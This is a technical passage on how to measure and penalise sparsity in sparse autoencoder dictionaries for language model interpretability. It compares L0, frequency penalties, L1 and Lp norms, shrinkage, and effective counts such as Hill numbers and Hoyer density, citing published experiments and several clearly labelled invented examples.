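Google DeepMind has continued to use frequency penalties. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Their main penalty pulls L0 towards a target $L_0^\star$:

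$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(L_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2$$

One approach adds a second penalty that targets high-frequency latents. An aggressive version eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

Because the target keeps L0 fixed, other latents have to make up for the firings that the second penalty removes. In the dictionary with ten latents that each fire on 90% of tokens, removing those ten while holding L0 at 50 would raise the average firing frequency of the others from 0.25% to 0.31%, a change that can't be detected from L0 alone.

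McDougall and colleagues also found that more frequent latents were slightly less interpretable. They tested this by asking a model to pick out the sequences on which a latent fires. The difference may be small only because the frequency penalty had already removed the latents that would have scored worst.

### Include, separate or penalise

The choice can change which architecture looks better. In these invented results, all three dictionaries have the same mean L0:

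| Dictionary | Mean L0 | From dense latents | From the rest | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 17 | 33 | 0.80 |
| Y | 50 | 2 | 48 | 0.79 |
| X, retrained with a frequency penalty | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.78 |

X is slightly better than Y when L0 includes dense latents. Excluding them makes X's lead look much larger, because X then seems to need 15 fewer latents. With the frequency penalty, X falls behind Y, though a fair comparison would apply a similar penalty to Y.

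Leaving dense latents out of L0 is the riskiest option because they would still improve the reconstruction without adding to L0. The imaginary dictionary that reconstructs everything with a few uninterpretable latents would then have almost perfect fidelity at a very low L0. The headline L0 should therefore include every latent, with the contribution from dense latents reported next to it, as in "L0 of 50, of which 17 comes from 50 latents that each fire on more than 10% of tokens". This also lets readers see when a difference between two architectures comes mainly from dense latents.

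The cutoff needs care, since a 10% cutoff counts a latent that fires on 9.9% of tokens as ordinary and one that fires on 10.1% as dense. Sun and colleagues plotted the proportion of dense latents at cutoffs of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and found that brief rises in the early layers appeared only at 5% and 10%. The cumulative curve avoids the need to choose a cutoff, and is especially useful for a penalised dictionary, where it would show whether many latents fall just below the cutoff.

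Reporting dense latents separately also better reflects how much work a reader has to do. Someone who goes through 1,000 tokens encoded with the example dictionary will see each of its ten most frequent latents about 900 times, but needs to read each label only once. This saves work only if the latent has a usable label, which dense latents often lack. Even with a good label, knowing that a dense latent fired reveals little about a particular token, although its activation value may still be informative and takes bits to send.

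Penalising frequency makes most sense when the goal is selectivity, for instance in a search for latents that pick out a small set of documents. It is harder to justify when the goal is to recover the network's own features, given the evidence that some of them are dense. A comparison should treat a penalised dictionary as a separate training method, with its own sparsity–fidelity frontier. Smith and colleagues' penalised JumpReLU dictionaries still compared well with TopK at equal L0, so dense latents can't be the whole reason for JumpReLU's good reconstruction in those runs.

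## Measuring total activation: L1 and Lp norms

A latent that fires on every token adds 1 to mean L0, even if its values are tiny. The L1 norm adds up the values instead:

$$\|z\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{D} |z_i|$$

Early dictionaries for language models used the L1 norm as their sparsity penalty because it is easy to train on. It is a much worse measure to report than L0. Most of its problems come from its dependence on the size of the activations, which also gives it a usable gradient.

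### Why training used L1

Hurley and Rickard note that exhaustive search is the only sure way to find the sparsest solution under L0. With a dictionary of 16,384 latents, finding the best code with 50 active latents this way means trying more than $10^{146}$ sets. Unlike L0, L1 has a useful gradient. Its slope is 1 for every active latent, so a penalty of weight $\lambda$ pushes each of them towards zero with constant force.

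L1 is also the best convex approximation to the count. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and a convex loss has no local minima in which training could get stuck. A latent with values between 0 and $M$ adds 0 to the count if its value $z$ is zero and 1 otherwise. The largest convex function that never exceeds this is the straight line $z/M$, and summing it over all latents gives L1 divided by $M$. The approximation is good for latents close to $M$ and poor for weak ones, since a latent at 1% of $M$ adds 0.01 instead of 1.

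In most settings, according to Hurley and Rickard, the L1 solution identifies which entries are active in the L0 solution, and linear programming finds the L1 solution quickly. Such results assume a fixed dictionary, but an SAE learns its decoder directions along with its codes. The reconstruction depends on the product of the two, so the overall problem isn't convex under any penalty. The success of L1 in signal processing was a good reason to try it on SAEs, but didn't guarantee that it would work there.

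### Why L1 depends on the decoder

If we halve every value in a code and double every decoder vector, the reconstruction and L0 stay the same but L1 halves. Repeating this would make L1 as small as we like. A ReLU dictionary can produce the smaller values exactly if we halve its encoder weights and biases.

This would spoil training as well as reporting, because the optimiser could escape the penalty without making a single latent inactive. One remedy is to keep all decoder directions at length 1. Another is to add up the latents' contributions (each value times the length of its decoder direction $d_i$), so that the two changes cancel:

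$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} |z_i|\,\|d_i\|_2$$

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a training recipe that weights values in this way, then converts the finished dictionary to unit directions to make analysis easier. The conversion multiplies each latent's encoder weights and bias by the length of its decoder vector, and divides the decoder vector by the same length. Predictions stay the same if any activation thresholds are also multiplied by that length.

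In the SAEBench dictionaries with decoder lengths between 0.45 and 0.74, raw L1 would be 1.35 to 2.2 times the corrected value.

Even with unit directions, L1 isn't comparable between models, because longer activations need larger values. If $k$ latents with equal values and orthogonal unit directions reconstruct an activation of length $\ell$, each has the value $\ell/\sqrt{k}$, so L1 is $\ell\sqrt{k}$. Anthropic rescales activations to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, much as Chaudhry and colleagues do, so that a given penalty weight has the same effect in models of different sizes. On that scale, such a code with 50 active latents would have an L1 of 160 in a model with 512 dimensions and 453 in one with 4,096.

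Dividing L1 by the activation's length would remove this difference, giving 7.1 for both. But this ratio grows only with the square root of the number of active latents, so four times as many would double it. If the directions are parallel, the ratio doesn't grow at all, because four latents at 1 add up to the same vector as one latent at 4 and have the same L1.

The normalised figure does have one diagnostic use. If L1 divided by the length of the reconstruction (excluding the decoder bias) exceeds $\sqrt{k}$, some of the active latents must partly cancel each other.

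### Shrinkage in one dimension

A low L1 can also mean that the penalty has made the values too small. Suppose a single latent has a unit direction and $a$ is the value that reconstructs the activation best. The loss $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ from the discussion of small activations then has slope $-2(a-z)+\lambda$. If $a$ is above $\lambda/2$, the slope is zero at $z = a-\lambda/2$, which is $\lambda/2$ below the best value. Otherwise the latent stays inactive.

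The quantity $\lambda/2$ is therefore both the cutoff below which latents are inactive and the amount that the penalty subtracts from every latent above the cutoff. Removing all latents with $a$ below 0.63 using L1 requires a $\lambda$ of 1.26. Each surviving latent is then reduced by 0.63, which adds 0.4 to the squared error. An L0 penalty with a $\lambda$ of 0.4 removes the same latents and leaves the others at their full values.

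ReLU makes it hard to avoid this trade-off. A ReLU encoder can suppress weak false positives by lowering its bias, but this also lowers strong activations unless the encoder's weights grow to compensate. A JumpReLU threshold can remove the weak activations without lowering the strong ones.

Gao and colleagues proposed measuring shrinkage in a trained dictionary by fixing which latents are active on each input, then adjusting only their values to minimise the reconstruction error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* applied this method to a toy network that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. At an L0 of about 4, the values in an L1 dictionary rose by an average of 22.5%, while those in a TopK dictionary barely changed (−0.05%).

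The adjustment also reduced the squared error by 91% for L1 and 65% for TopK. Since the TopK values had no systematic bias, much of the L1 improvement may have come from correcting errors other than shrinkage. The change in average value is therefore a cleaner measure of shrinkage.

### Lp norms between summing and counting

The Lp quasi-norm raises each value to a power $p$ between 0 and 1 before adding:

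$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} |z_i|^p$$

Hurley and Rickard also raise the sum to the power $1/p$. This does not change which of two codes counts as sparser, but it can change which of two dictionaries ranks as sparser after averaging over tokens, so a paper should state which version it uses.

With the plain sum, one latent at 4 and four latents at 1 compare as follows:

| Code | $p = 1$ (L1) | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.25$ | $p = 0.1$ | L0 |
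|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

L1 is the same for both codes, but the sum of square roots is twice as large for the second. As $p$ approaches zero, any positive value raised to the power $p$ approaches 1, so the sum approaches a count of the nonzero values. The sum also becomes less sensitive to scale. Halving every value lowers it by 50% at $p = 1$, by 29% at $p = 0.5$ and by 7% at $p = 0.1$.

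Lowering $p$ also makes the measure more sensitive to values near zero. A thousand latents at 0.0001 add only 0.1 to L1, but they add 10 to the sum of square roots, as much as a single latent at 100. A measure with a low $p$ therefore has much the same problem with tiny activations as L0, and it is harder to interpret.

The steep slope near zero causes problems in training. The slope of $\sqrt{z}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{z})$, which is 0.25 at a value of 4, 50 at a value of 0.0001, and infinite at zero. Zero is therefore a local minimum for every latent, even one that would greatly improve the reconstruction at a higher value, because the loss rises before it falls as the value increases from zero. This makes it hard for a latent that has reached zero to increase again, and the result depends on where training starts.

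Square roots do reduce shrinkage. These are the solutions to the one-dimensional problem with $\lambda = 0.4$:

| Penalty | Smallest $a$ that activates the latent | Smallest active value | Value when $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.20 | just above 0 | 2.80 |
| Square root | 0.51 | 0.34 | 2.94 |
| L0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.00 |

The square root penalty creates a gap between zero and the smallest active value, as L0 does, and shrinks strong latents much less than L1 does.

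Lucia Quirke trained SAEs with this penalty on Pythia-70M, and *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* compares them with L1 dictionaries. The new SAEs needed fewer active latents for the same prediction loss, except near an L0 of 15, where they did worse. The most striking improvement was in the length of the reconstructions, as expected from less shrinkage, and the median active value rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

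Taking the fourth root gave worse results than the square root. The square root dictionaries had more latents that fire very rarely, which Anthropic had found to be mostly uninterpretable. Quirke had the impression of fewer weak, meaningless activations, but the post reports no systematic test of interpretability.

Penalising $\sqrt{0.1z}$ is the same as penalising $\sqrt{z}$ with a smaller $\lambda$, because $\sqrt{0.1z} \approx 0.32\sqrt{z}$. The post suggests this rescaling to change which values the penalty targets, but a power has no built-in scale that separates weak values from strong ones. A penalty that treats 0.01 as noise and 0.1 as a real activation needs a different shape.

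### Penalties that level off

The function $\tanh(cz)$ rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1, so each clearly active latent costs about the same. The function $z/(z+\varepsilon)$ does so more gradually. The constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ set the scale at which a latent begins to count as active. The table shows what a single latent costs under several penalties:

| Penalty | Value 0.01 | Value 0.1 | Value 1 | Value 4 |
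|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| $\sqrt{z}$ | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $\tanh(4z)$ | 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $z/(z+0.2)$ | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| $\log(1+z^2)$ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.83 |

The logarithmic penalty favours concentrating large activations but spreading small ones. It is 2.83 for one latent at 4 and 3.22 for two at 2, whereas it is 0.039 for one latent at 0.2 and 0.020 for two at 0.1. Hurley and Rickard mention this flaw, which is serious for dictionaries because it encourages the many weak activations that make codes hard to read.

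Because the penalty levels off, it has little effect on strong latents, which removes most of the shrinkage. The slope of $\tanh(4z)$ is 4 at zero but only 0.005 at a value of 1. For the same reason, the penalty does almost nothing to turn off a latent that is already strong, even if other latents could supply most of what it contributes.

The sum of $\tanh(cz)$ is an L0 with a soft threshold near $1/c$. With $c = 4$, a contribution of 0.25 counts as 0.76 of a latent. A paper has to report $c$ and the scale of the activations with this measure, as with any cutoff.

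### Early dictionaries trained with other penalties

Farrell tested the function $z/(z+\varepsilon)$ in *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*. The dictionaries had 24,576 latents, came from an early layer of GPT-2 small, and used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The loss also included a term that penalised latents firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. These are the results for the published L1 dictionary that served as the reference and for three of the five new ones:

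| Penalty | Mean L0 | Squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (reference) | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| $z/(z+0.2)$, low weight | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| $z/(z+0.2)$, medium weight | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| $z/(z+0.2)$, high weight | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The last dictionary has a lower error than the reference and about a third fewer active latents. Yet the new dictionaries have substantially higher L1 norms, even though all decoder directions have the same length. Ranking by L1 would therefore make the reference look sparser, although it has more active latents than two of the three in the table.

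The new dictionaries also used a term for rare latents. In reply to a reader, Farrell reported runs with one change at a time. The new penalty without that term left half or more of the latents dead, with an error several times higher. L1 with the term reached a similar error to the new dictionaries but had about twice their L0. The new penalty therefore seems to have roughly halved L0 at similar error, but only when the term for rare latents kept the latents alive.

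The new dictionaries also had more latents that fire on over 20% of tokens, including one that fired on 99%. The weak push on strong latents might explain this, but Farrell saw no such latents with a tanh penalty, which pushes even less on large values. Tanh was less effective than the main penalty at reducing L0 and error together.

There is little evidence on interpretability. Farrell inspected some randomly chosen latents and found them interpretable, but did not compare them with latents from the reference L1 dictionary. About 10% of the new latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some latent in that dictionary, and half were above 0.69. Two dictionaries trained with the new penalty were about as similar to each other. Without the same figure for two L1 dictionaries, it's hard to say whether the penalty changed which features the SAE finds.

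An early experiment on OthelloGPT used a more objective test. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, so the facts it needs to track are known. There are 180 of them, each giving the state of one square (empty, or holding one player's piece). The experimenter counted the facts that at least one latent could detect on its own with an AUC above 0.9.

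| Training method | Facts detected |
|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 1 |
| L1 | 29 |
| Smoothed L0 | 38 |
| TopK | 34 |
| Leaky TopK | 45 |

These are the best results from small, informal searches over settings. An earlier L1 run by another researcher detected 33 facts, so a difference of four is within the variation between runs. The gap between 29 and 38 is more suggestive, but the experimenter did not consider any of the results strong evidence for replacing L1.

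The "smoothed L0" penalty is also further from L0 than its name suggests. It replaces the jump at zero with an S-shaped curve, and in the best run the curve leveled off only at a value of 10. A latent with a value of 1 added only 0.025 to the penalty, while an inactive one added 0.01. Unsurprisingly, about a third of the latents had values above 1 on an average input.

Leaky TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and scales the rest down instead of setting them to zero. In the best run, $k$ was 70 and the other values could be as high as 0.5, so every latent with a positive pre-activation still counted towards L0. Leaky TopK detected the most facts, but it would look like one of the least sparse methods if we counted non-zero values. Because L0 differed so widely between methods, we can't tell from the experiment which penalty is best at a given sparsity.

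The toy network in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* allows a comparison at more closely matched L0. The network represents 22 of its 32 features well. TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 4 had a closely matching direction for all 22 in each of three runs, while L1 dictionaries with an L0 of 4.4 had one for 77% of them on average. At higher L0, TopK still had a much lower error but no longer found more features. It found 23% of them with an L0 of 9, the same share as L1 with an L0 of 10.7.

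### What replaced the L1 penalty

Anthropic reviewed several new training methods and attributed their better balance of L0 and error mainly to reduced shrinkage. The newer designs either select the active latents directly, as TopK and BatchTopK do, or combine a jump in the activation function with a penalty that approximates L0. Researchers now use L1 dictionaries mostly as baselines.

To train on L0 itself, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the method from the introduction, which looks only at tokens close to a latent's threshold $\theta$. If $h$ is the latent's pre-activation, its firing frequency is the probability that $h$ exceeds $\theta$, and the share of tokens in a window of width $w$ gives an estimate of the slope:

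$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,P(h>\theta) \approx -\frac{1}{w}\,P\!\left(|h-\theta|<\frac{w}{2}\right)$$

If 30 of 10,000 tokens fall in a window of width 0.02, the estimated slope is −0.15, and raising the threshold by 0.01 should lower the firing frequency by 0.0015. A narrower window contains fewer tokens, which makes the estimate noisier, but a wider one includes tokens that a small change in the threshold wouldn't affect.

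The penalty itself is then the same quantity that papers report, and it exerts no pull on the size of active values.

Anthropic's 2025 recipe combines JumpReLU with a tanh penalty on decoder-weighted values, with $c = 4$. It uses estimated gradients to train all the dictionary's parameters, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues use them only for the thresholds. The penalty begins to level off around 0.25, which is 0.4% of an average activation's length in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

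Training starts with about 10,000 active latents per input, and the penalty's weight rises steadily from zero until training ends. This should help with local minima at zero, because latents can become useful before the penalty gets strong. A separate small penalty on latents that don't fire keeps them from dying, much like Farrell's extra term. Anthropic presents the recipe as a starting point and has not tested each choice separately.

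Replacing L1 may help little if the dictionary still uses ReLU. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned their L1 dictionary for Pythia-160m at a fixed L0, the prediction loss it added to the model fell only from 0.404 to 0.358 with ReLU, but to 0.187 with the trainable activation function. Fine-tuning used about 4% as many tokens as the original training, so a ReLU dictionary trained from scratch without L1 might improve more, as Farrell's results suggest.

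Yin and colleagues also checked whether their dictionaries had become less useful for detecting concepts. Classifiers that used all the latents were 93.71% accurate, compared with 93.69% for the original ReLU dictionary, so the better reconstruction neither harmed nor visibly improved detection in this test. Because such classifiers can combine many latents that make little sense individually, the test doesn't show whether changing the penalty makes single latents easier to understand.

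## Computing an effective number of active latents

L0 gives an activation of 0.0001 the same weight as one of 100, and L1 changes with the units. An effective count avoids both problems by weighting each latent by its share of the code's total activation:

$$s_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}$$

The shares add up to 1, and doubling every value leaves them unchanged. As with L1, the values first need to be weighted by decoder length. As with the Gini index, the measure needs a stated rule for tokens with no active latents.

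### From shares to a count

Ecologists have a similar problem when a few species make up most of a forest. *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity* (Tuomisto, 2017) defines diversity as the number of equally abundant species that would give the observed mean share. Ten equally active latents each have a share of 0.1, so the effective number is the reciprocal of the mean share, 10. For unequally active latents, we weight each latent by its own share when taking the mean, then take the reciprocal.

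The answer depends on which kind of mean we use. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill put the main options into one family, now called the Hill numbers:

$$K_q = \left(\sum_{i:\,s_i>0} s_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The number $q$ is the order. If $n$ latents have equal shares, the sum is $n \cdot n^{-q} = n^{1-q}$, so $K_q$ is $n$ at every order.

At order 0, each active latent adds $s_i^0 = 1$ to the sum, so $K_0$ equals L0. Order 0 corresponds to the harmonic mean of the shares.

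At order 1, the exponent would be 1/0, so we take the logarithm and let $q$ approach 1:

$$\ln K_1 = \lim_{q \to 1} \frac{\ln \sum_i s_i^{\,q}}{1-q} = -\sum_i s_i \ln s_i = H$$

The numerator and denominator both approach zero, so L'Hôpital's rule replaces them with their derivatives, $\sum_i s_i \ln s_i$ and −1. Their ratio is $H$, the Shannon entropy of the shares, so $K_1 = e^H$, which corresponds to the geometric mean. The exponential matters because entropy is closer to a code length than to a count. Doubling the number of equal latents from eight to sixteen raises the entropy only from 3 bits to 4.

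Order 2 corresponds to the ordinary arithmetic mean:

$$K_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i\right)^2}{\sum_i z_i^2} = \frac{\|z\|_1^2}{\|z\|_2^2}$$

The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, which is never larger than the arithmetic mean. Taking reciprocals reverses these inequalities, so $K_0 \ge K_1 \ge K_2$, and the three are equal only if all active values are equal. As the order increases, the count approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

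$K_2$ is the "soft" measure that Lopes uses in compressed sensing, the reconstruction of a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. In *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012), he points out that reconstruction methods often assume a sparsity level and impose it on the solution. He warns in *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) that counting the non-zero entries of that solution risks circular reasoning. Measuring the L0 of a TopK dictionary is circular in the same way, because the trainer chose it. $K_2$ can still vary from token to token, depending on how evenly the $k$ latents share the activation.

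### Two codes with an L0 of 10

Suppose code A has ten activations of 1, and code B has one of 8, one of 4 and eight of 0.1. Code A has an effective count of 10 at every order. Code B's activations sum to 12.8, so the shares are 62.5%, 31.25% and eight of 0.78%. At order 2, its count is $12.8^2/(8^2 + 4^2 + 8 \times 0.1^2) = 163.84/80.08$, or about 2.0. At order 1, the entropy is 0.294 + 0.363 + 0.303 = 0.960, and its exponential is about 2.6. The eight weak latents contribute the last term, which is nearly a third of the entropy, with only 6% of the activation.

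| Code | Weight of each latent | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Value or squared value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Value | 10 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| B | Squared value | 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The last row uses squared activations to compute the shares. This suits questions about reconstruction because, for orthogonal unit directions, a latent's squared value is the error from leaving it out. Squaring also makes the strongest latent dominate more, since the latent at 4 now has a quarter of the weight of the latent at 8 instead of half. The kurtosis in Hurley and Rickard's comparison is exactly the reciprocal of this order-2 count with squared weights. Depending on the order and weight they use, two papers could correctly report "effective L0" figures of 2.6 and 1.5 for the same code, so a paper has to state both choices.

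Order 1 is a little more sensitive to noise than order 2. If a code has only the activations 8 and 4, adding a thousand latents with activations of 0.0001 each raises the order-1 count from 1.89 to 2.09 and the order-2 count from 1.80 to 1.83. Someone who wants to read the label of every active latent still needs L0, since code B has ten labels to read.

### One count per token or one per dictionary

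To compare an effective count with mean L0, we compute the count for each token and then average. The order matters. If one token has a count of 1 and another has 9, the average is 5, but averaging their mean shares (1 and 1/9) first and then taking the reciprocal would give 1.8.

We can also add up each latent's values over the whole data set and compute one set of shares for the dictionary. The resulting pooled count measures how many latents the dictionary uses overall, rather than per token. If a dictionary has 1,000 latents, exactly one fires on each token, always with the same value, and each fires equally often, then the mean count per token is 1 and the pooled count is 1,000.

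The order can change a pooled count greatly. In the earlier example of a dictionary with 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of 50, ten latents each fire on 90% of tokens. If the others fire equally often and all active values are equal, the pooled count is 16,384 at order 0, about 6,900 at order 1 and about 305 at order 2. The ten dense latents provide 18% of the firings but account for most of the sum of squared shares.

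### Hoyer's normalised ratio

Since $\|z\|_1/\|z\|_2$ is the square root of $K_2$, Hoyer's measure is the order-2 count on another scale:

$$\text{Hoyer}(z) = \frac{\sqrt{D} - \|z\|_1/\|z\|_2}{\sqrt{D} - 1} = \frac{\sqrt{D} - \sqrt{K_2}}{\sqrt{D} - 1}$$

Hoyer sparsity is 1 if a single latent is active and 0 if all $D$ latents are equally active. In a dictionary with 16,384 latents, it is 0.983 for code A and 0.997 for code B. The corresponding values of $K_2$ are 10 and 2.0, which make the difference easier to see. $K_2$ also does not change with the dictionary's width, so it is the better figure to report for codes.

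The normalisation is less of a problem when the vector holds one latent's values on many tokens, because dictionaries of any width can use the same number of tokens. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses the ratio this way as a training penalty. An ordinary latent measures how far an activation points in one direction. Each latent in this paper multiplies two such measurements, $z_i = (l_i \cdot x)(r_i \cdot x)$, and the autoencoder reconstructs the products of pairs of activation entries instead of the entries themselves. This is meant to capture concepts that occupy curved or multi-dimensional regions, which single directions represent poorly.

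These latents have no threshold, so they are rarely exactly zero and L0 would count almost all of them. But their values can be very concentrated. For one latent that responds to possessive pronouns, 99% of 128,000 sampled activations were smaller than 0.00002.

The penalty is the Hoyer density, which is 1 minus Hoyer's measure. For a latent's values $z_i$ on the $n$ tokens of a batch, it is

$$\text{density}(z_i) = \frac{\|z_i\|_1/\|z_i\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

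Shrinking all of a latent's values reduces an L1 penalty but leaves the density unchanged. Dooms and Gauderis chose density to avoid shrinkage and the dead latents that can follow.

Densities are easy to misread because, in a large batch, a latent's density is roughly the square root of $K_2/n$, the effective fraction of tokens on which it is active. Random values from a bell curve have a density of about 0.8, which corresponds to 64% of tokens. Dooms and Gauderis state that the density of a latent active on $k$ tokens is at most proportional to $k$, but the maximum is actually $(\sqrt{k}-1)/(\sqrt{n}-1)$. For a latent active on 1% of tokens, this is about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

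On one layer of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, the penalty lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making reconstruction worse. For a single latent, this would mean going from being active on 36% of tokens to 4%. Stronger penalties increased the reconstruction error, and about 2% of latents stayed dense even at the strongest setting.

The shape of the penalty may help explain why. A latent that fires with equal strength on a fraction $p$ of tokens has a density of about $\sqrt{p}$. Reducing its frequency from 1% to 0.25% therefore lowers the penalty about as much as reducing it from 90% to 81%, although the second change removes twelve times as many firings. The frequency penalty that Smith and colleagues added to JumpReLU dictionaries instead penalizes each firing more if the latent already fires often.

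*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned offset $b_i$ and penalises the density of $z_i - b_i$, so a latent counts as inactive when it is near $b_i$ rather than near zero. Suppose a latent has the values 5, 5, 5 and 9 on four tokens. Its order-2 count is 3.7, but subtracting an offset of 5 reduces the count to 1. A latent can now have a low density by staying near any fixed value, so a low density no longer shows that the latent is usually near zero.

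About 10% of the latents were dense in one of the newer autoencoders, trained on a layer of Qwen 3.5. We can't compare this directly with the earlier 2%, because the models, the penalty weights and the form of the latents all differ. Neither paper includes a comparison with the same autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty, so it's unclear how much the scale-invariant penalty itself helps.

The penalty's weight also affects which latents an autoencoder learns. When Dooms and colleagues varied only this weight, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50% between autoencoders. But the spaces that the latents span agreed by more than 90% when the autoencoders had similar sparsity levels.

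The order-2 formula also applies to the internal structure of a latent. Each of the newer latents can combine several directions $j$ with different weights $\lambda_j$. The effective number of directions is the "effective rank" $(\sum_j |\lambda_j|)^2/\sum_j \lambda_j^2$. A latent can have a high effective rank and still fire on very few tokens.

### Estimating how many features a layer represents

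In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use a pooled order-1 count to measure superposition. They train an SAE on a layer, sum each latent's values over all samples, and compute the entropy of the latents' shares of the total. The exponential of this entropy is $F$, the number of "effective features". They measure superposition as $F$ divided by the number of neurons, so a layer with 2 neurons and 5 effective features scores 2.5.

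Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, and cite Shannon's source coding theorem. The theorem doesn't support this, because it concerns the average length of messages that each encode one randomly drawn symbol, whereas an activation contains many features at once. If ten independent features had the strengths in code B, $F$ would be 2.6, but a layer would need ten dimensions to represent them linearly without interference. Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ mainly to compare networks under identical settings, a use that doesn't depend on this interpretation.

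Their argument for using activation values as weights also has a gap. They claim that the L1 penalty makes each value proportional to the latent's contribution to reconstruction. But shrinkage subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each value, which reduces the shares of weak latents. For example, contributions of 1 and 0.25 have an order-1 count of 1.65. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the activation values are 0.8 and 0.05, which give a count of only 1.25.

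The main validation used 100 toy networks that each compress 20 known features into 5 neurons. Bereska and colleagues first measured superposition from each network's weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on its activations. The SAE-based measure correlated at 0.94 with the weight-based one. This is good evidence that the method ranks networks correctly, but weaker evidence that its absolute counts are right, since the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were double the true value.

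A second test varied dictionary width for networks with 64 hidden neurons. With an L1 weight of at least 0.1, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the number of neurons. With a weight of 0.01, $F$ kept growing, apparently because the SAE split single features into several latents. With a weight of 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. So $F$ depends on the SAE's training as well as on the network.

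The strongest evidence for the absolute numbers comes from small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The estimates were 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the networks below these sizes, $F$ fell along with the number of dimensions and performance eventually collapsed. This suggests that $F$ was close to the number of dimensions the tasks needed, at least in networks this simple.

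Results from larger networks are harder to check. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 of 32,768 latents fired at least once. The text of the paper gives $F$ as 5,600, while a figure caption gives 10,000 for the same layer. The layer has 512 neurons, so there are either about 11 or about 20 effective features per neuron. Both values of $F$ are pooled counts, so neither measures how many latents are active on a typical token.

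Changes in $F$ can also have more than one cause. Bereska and colleagues found that training image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs (images altered to cause mistakes) as much as doubled $F$ for two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% for ten-class tasks. They interpret this as networks adding or removing features, but $F$ also rises if the same features become more equal in strength. For example, two latents with shares of 99% and 1% have an $F$ of 1.06, which rises to 2 if their shares become equal. Reporting the order-0 count with $F$ would help separate the two explanations.

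### Weighting latents by their effect on the output

Like TopK selection, all these counts rest on the assumption that larger activations matter more. Bereska and colleagues list this among their assumptions and describe several ways it can fail. An SAE may reconstruct details that the network never uses, later layers may combine features non-linearly, and a feature's importance may depend on its context. A small activation can also matter a lot if later layers respond strongly to a small movement in a particular direction.

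The cutoff experiment on Pythia-70M suggests that weak activations matter collectively. But it removed many at once, so it doesn't show whether any single activation mattered more than its size would imply.

A more direct approach is to replace activation values with causal effects:

1. Run the language model with the full reconstruction in place, and record its output.
2. Set one active latent to zero, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes.
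3. Repeat for every active latent, and divide each effect by the sum of the effects.
4. Compute a Hill number from these shares.

Suppose that in code B, removing the latent at 8 changes the output by 0.2, removing the latent at 4 changes it by 0.1, and removing one of the latents at 0.1 changes it by 0.3. The other seven have no effect. The shares of the total effect are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the order-2 count rises from 2.0 to 2.6. The bigger change is in which latents contribute most to the count, because the one with the largest effect had less than 1% of the activation. Two counts can therefore be similar even when completely different latents matter under each measure, so the correlation between the two sets of shares is also worth reporting.

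This method is expensive, since a token with 50 active latents needs 50 extra runs. A cheaper estimate multiplies each latent's value by the slope of the output measure with respect to that value, which takes a single backward pass:

$$e_i \approx \left| z_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i} \right|$$

Here $m$ could be the prediction loss or the model's score for a particular word. The estimate is accurate only if $m$ changes almost linearly as the latent goes to zero, so it is likely to be least reliable for strongly active latents.

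Removing latents one at a time also has problems. If two latents carry the same information and either is enough, removing one has no effect, so both get a share of zero. If two latents only work together, each gets credit for the whole effect. Removing a latent can also improve the prediction, so one has to decide whether to count the size of any change or only the harm. The result also depends on which output is measured, because a latent that doesn't affect the next word may affect a word several positions later.

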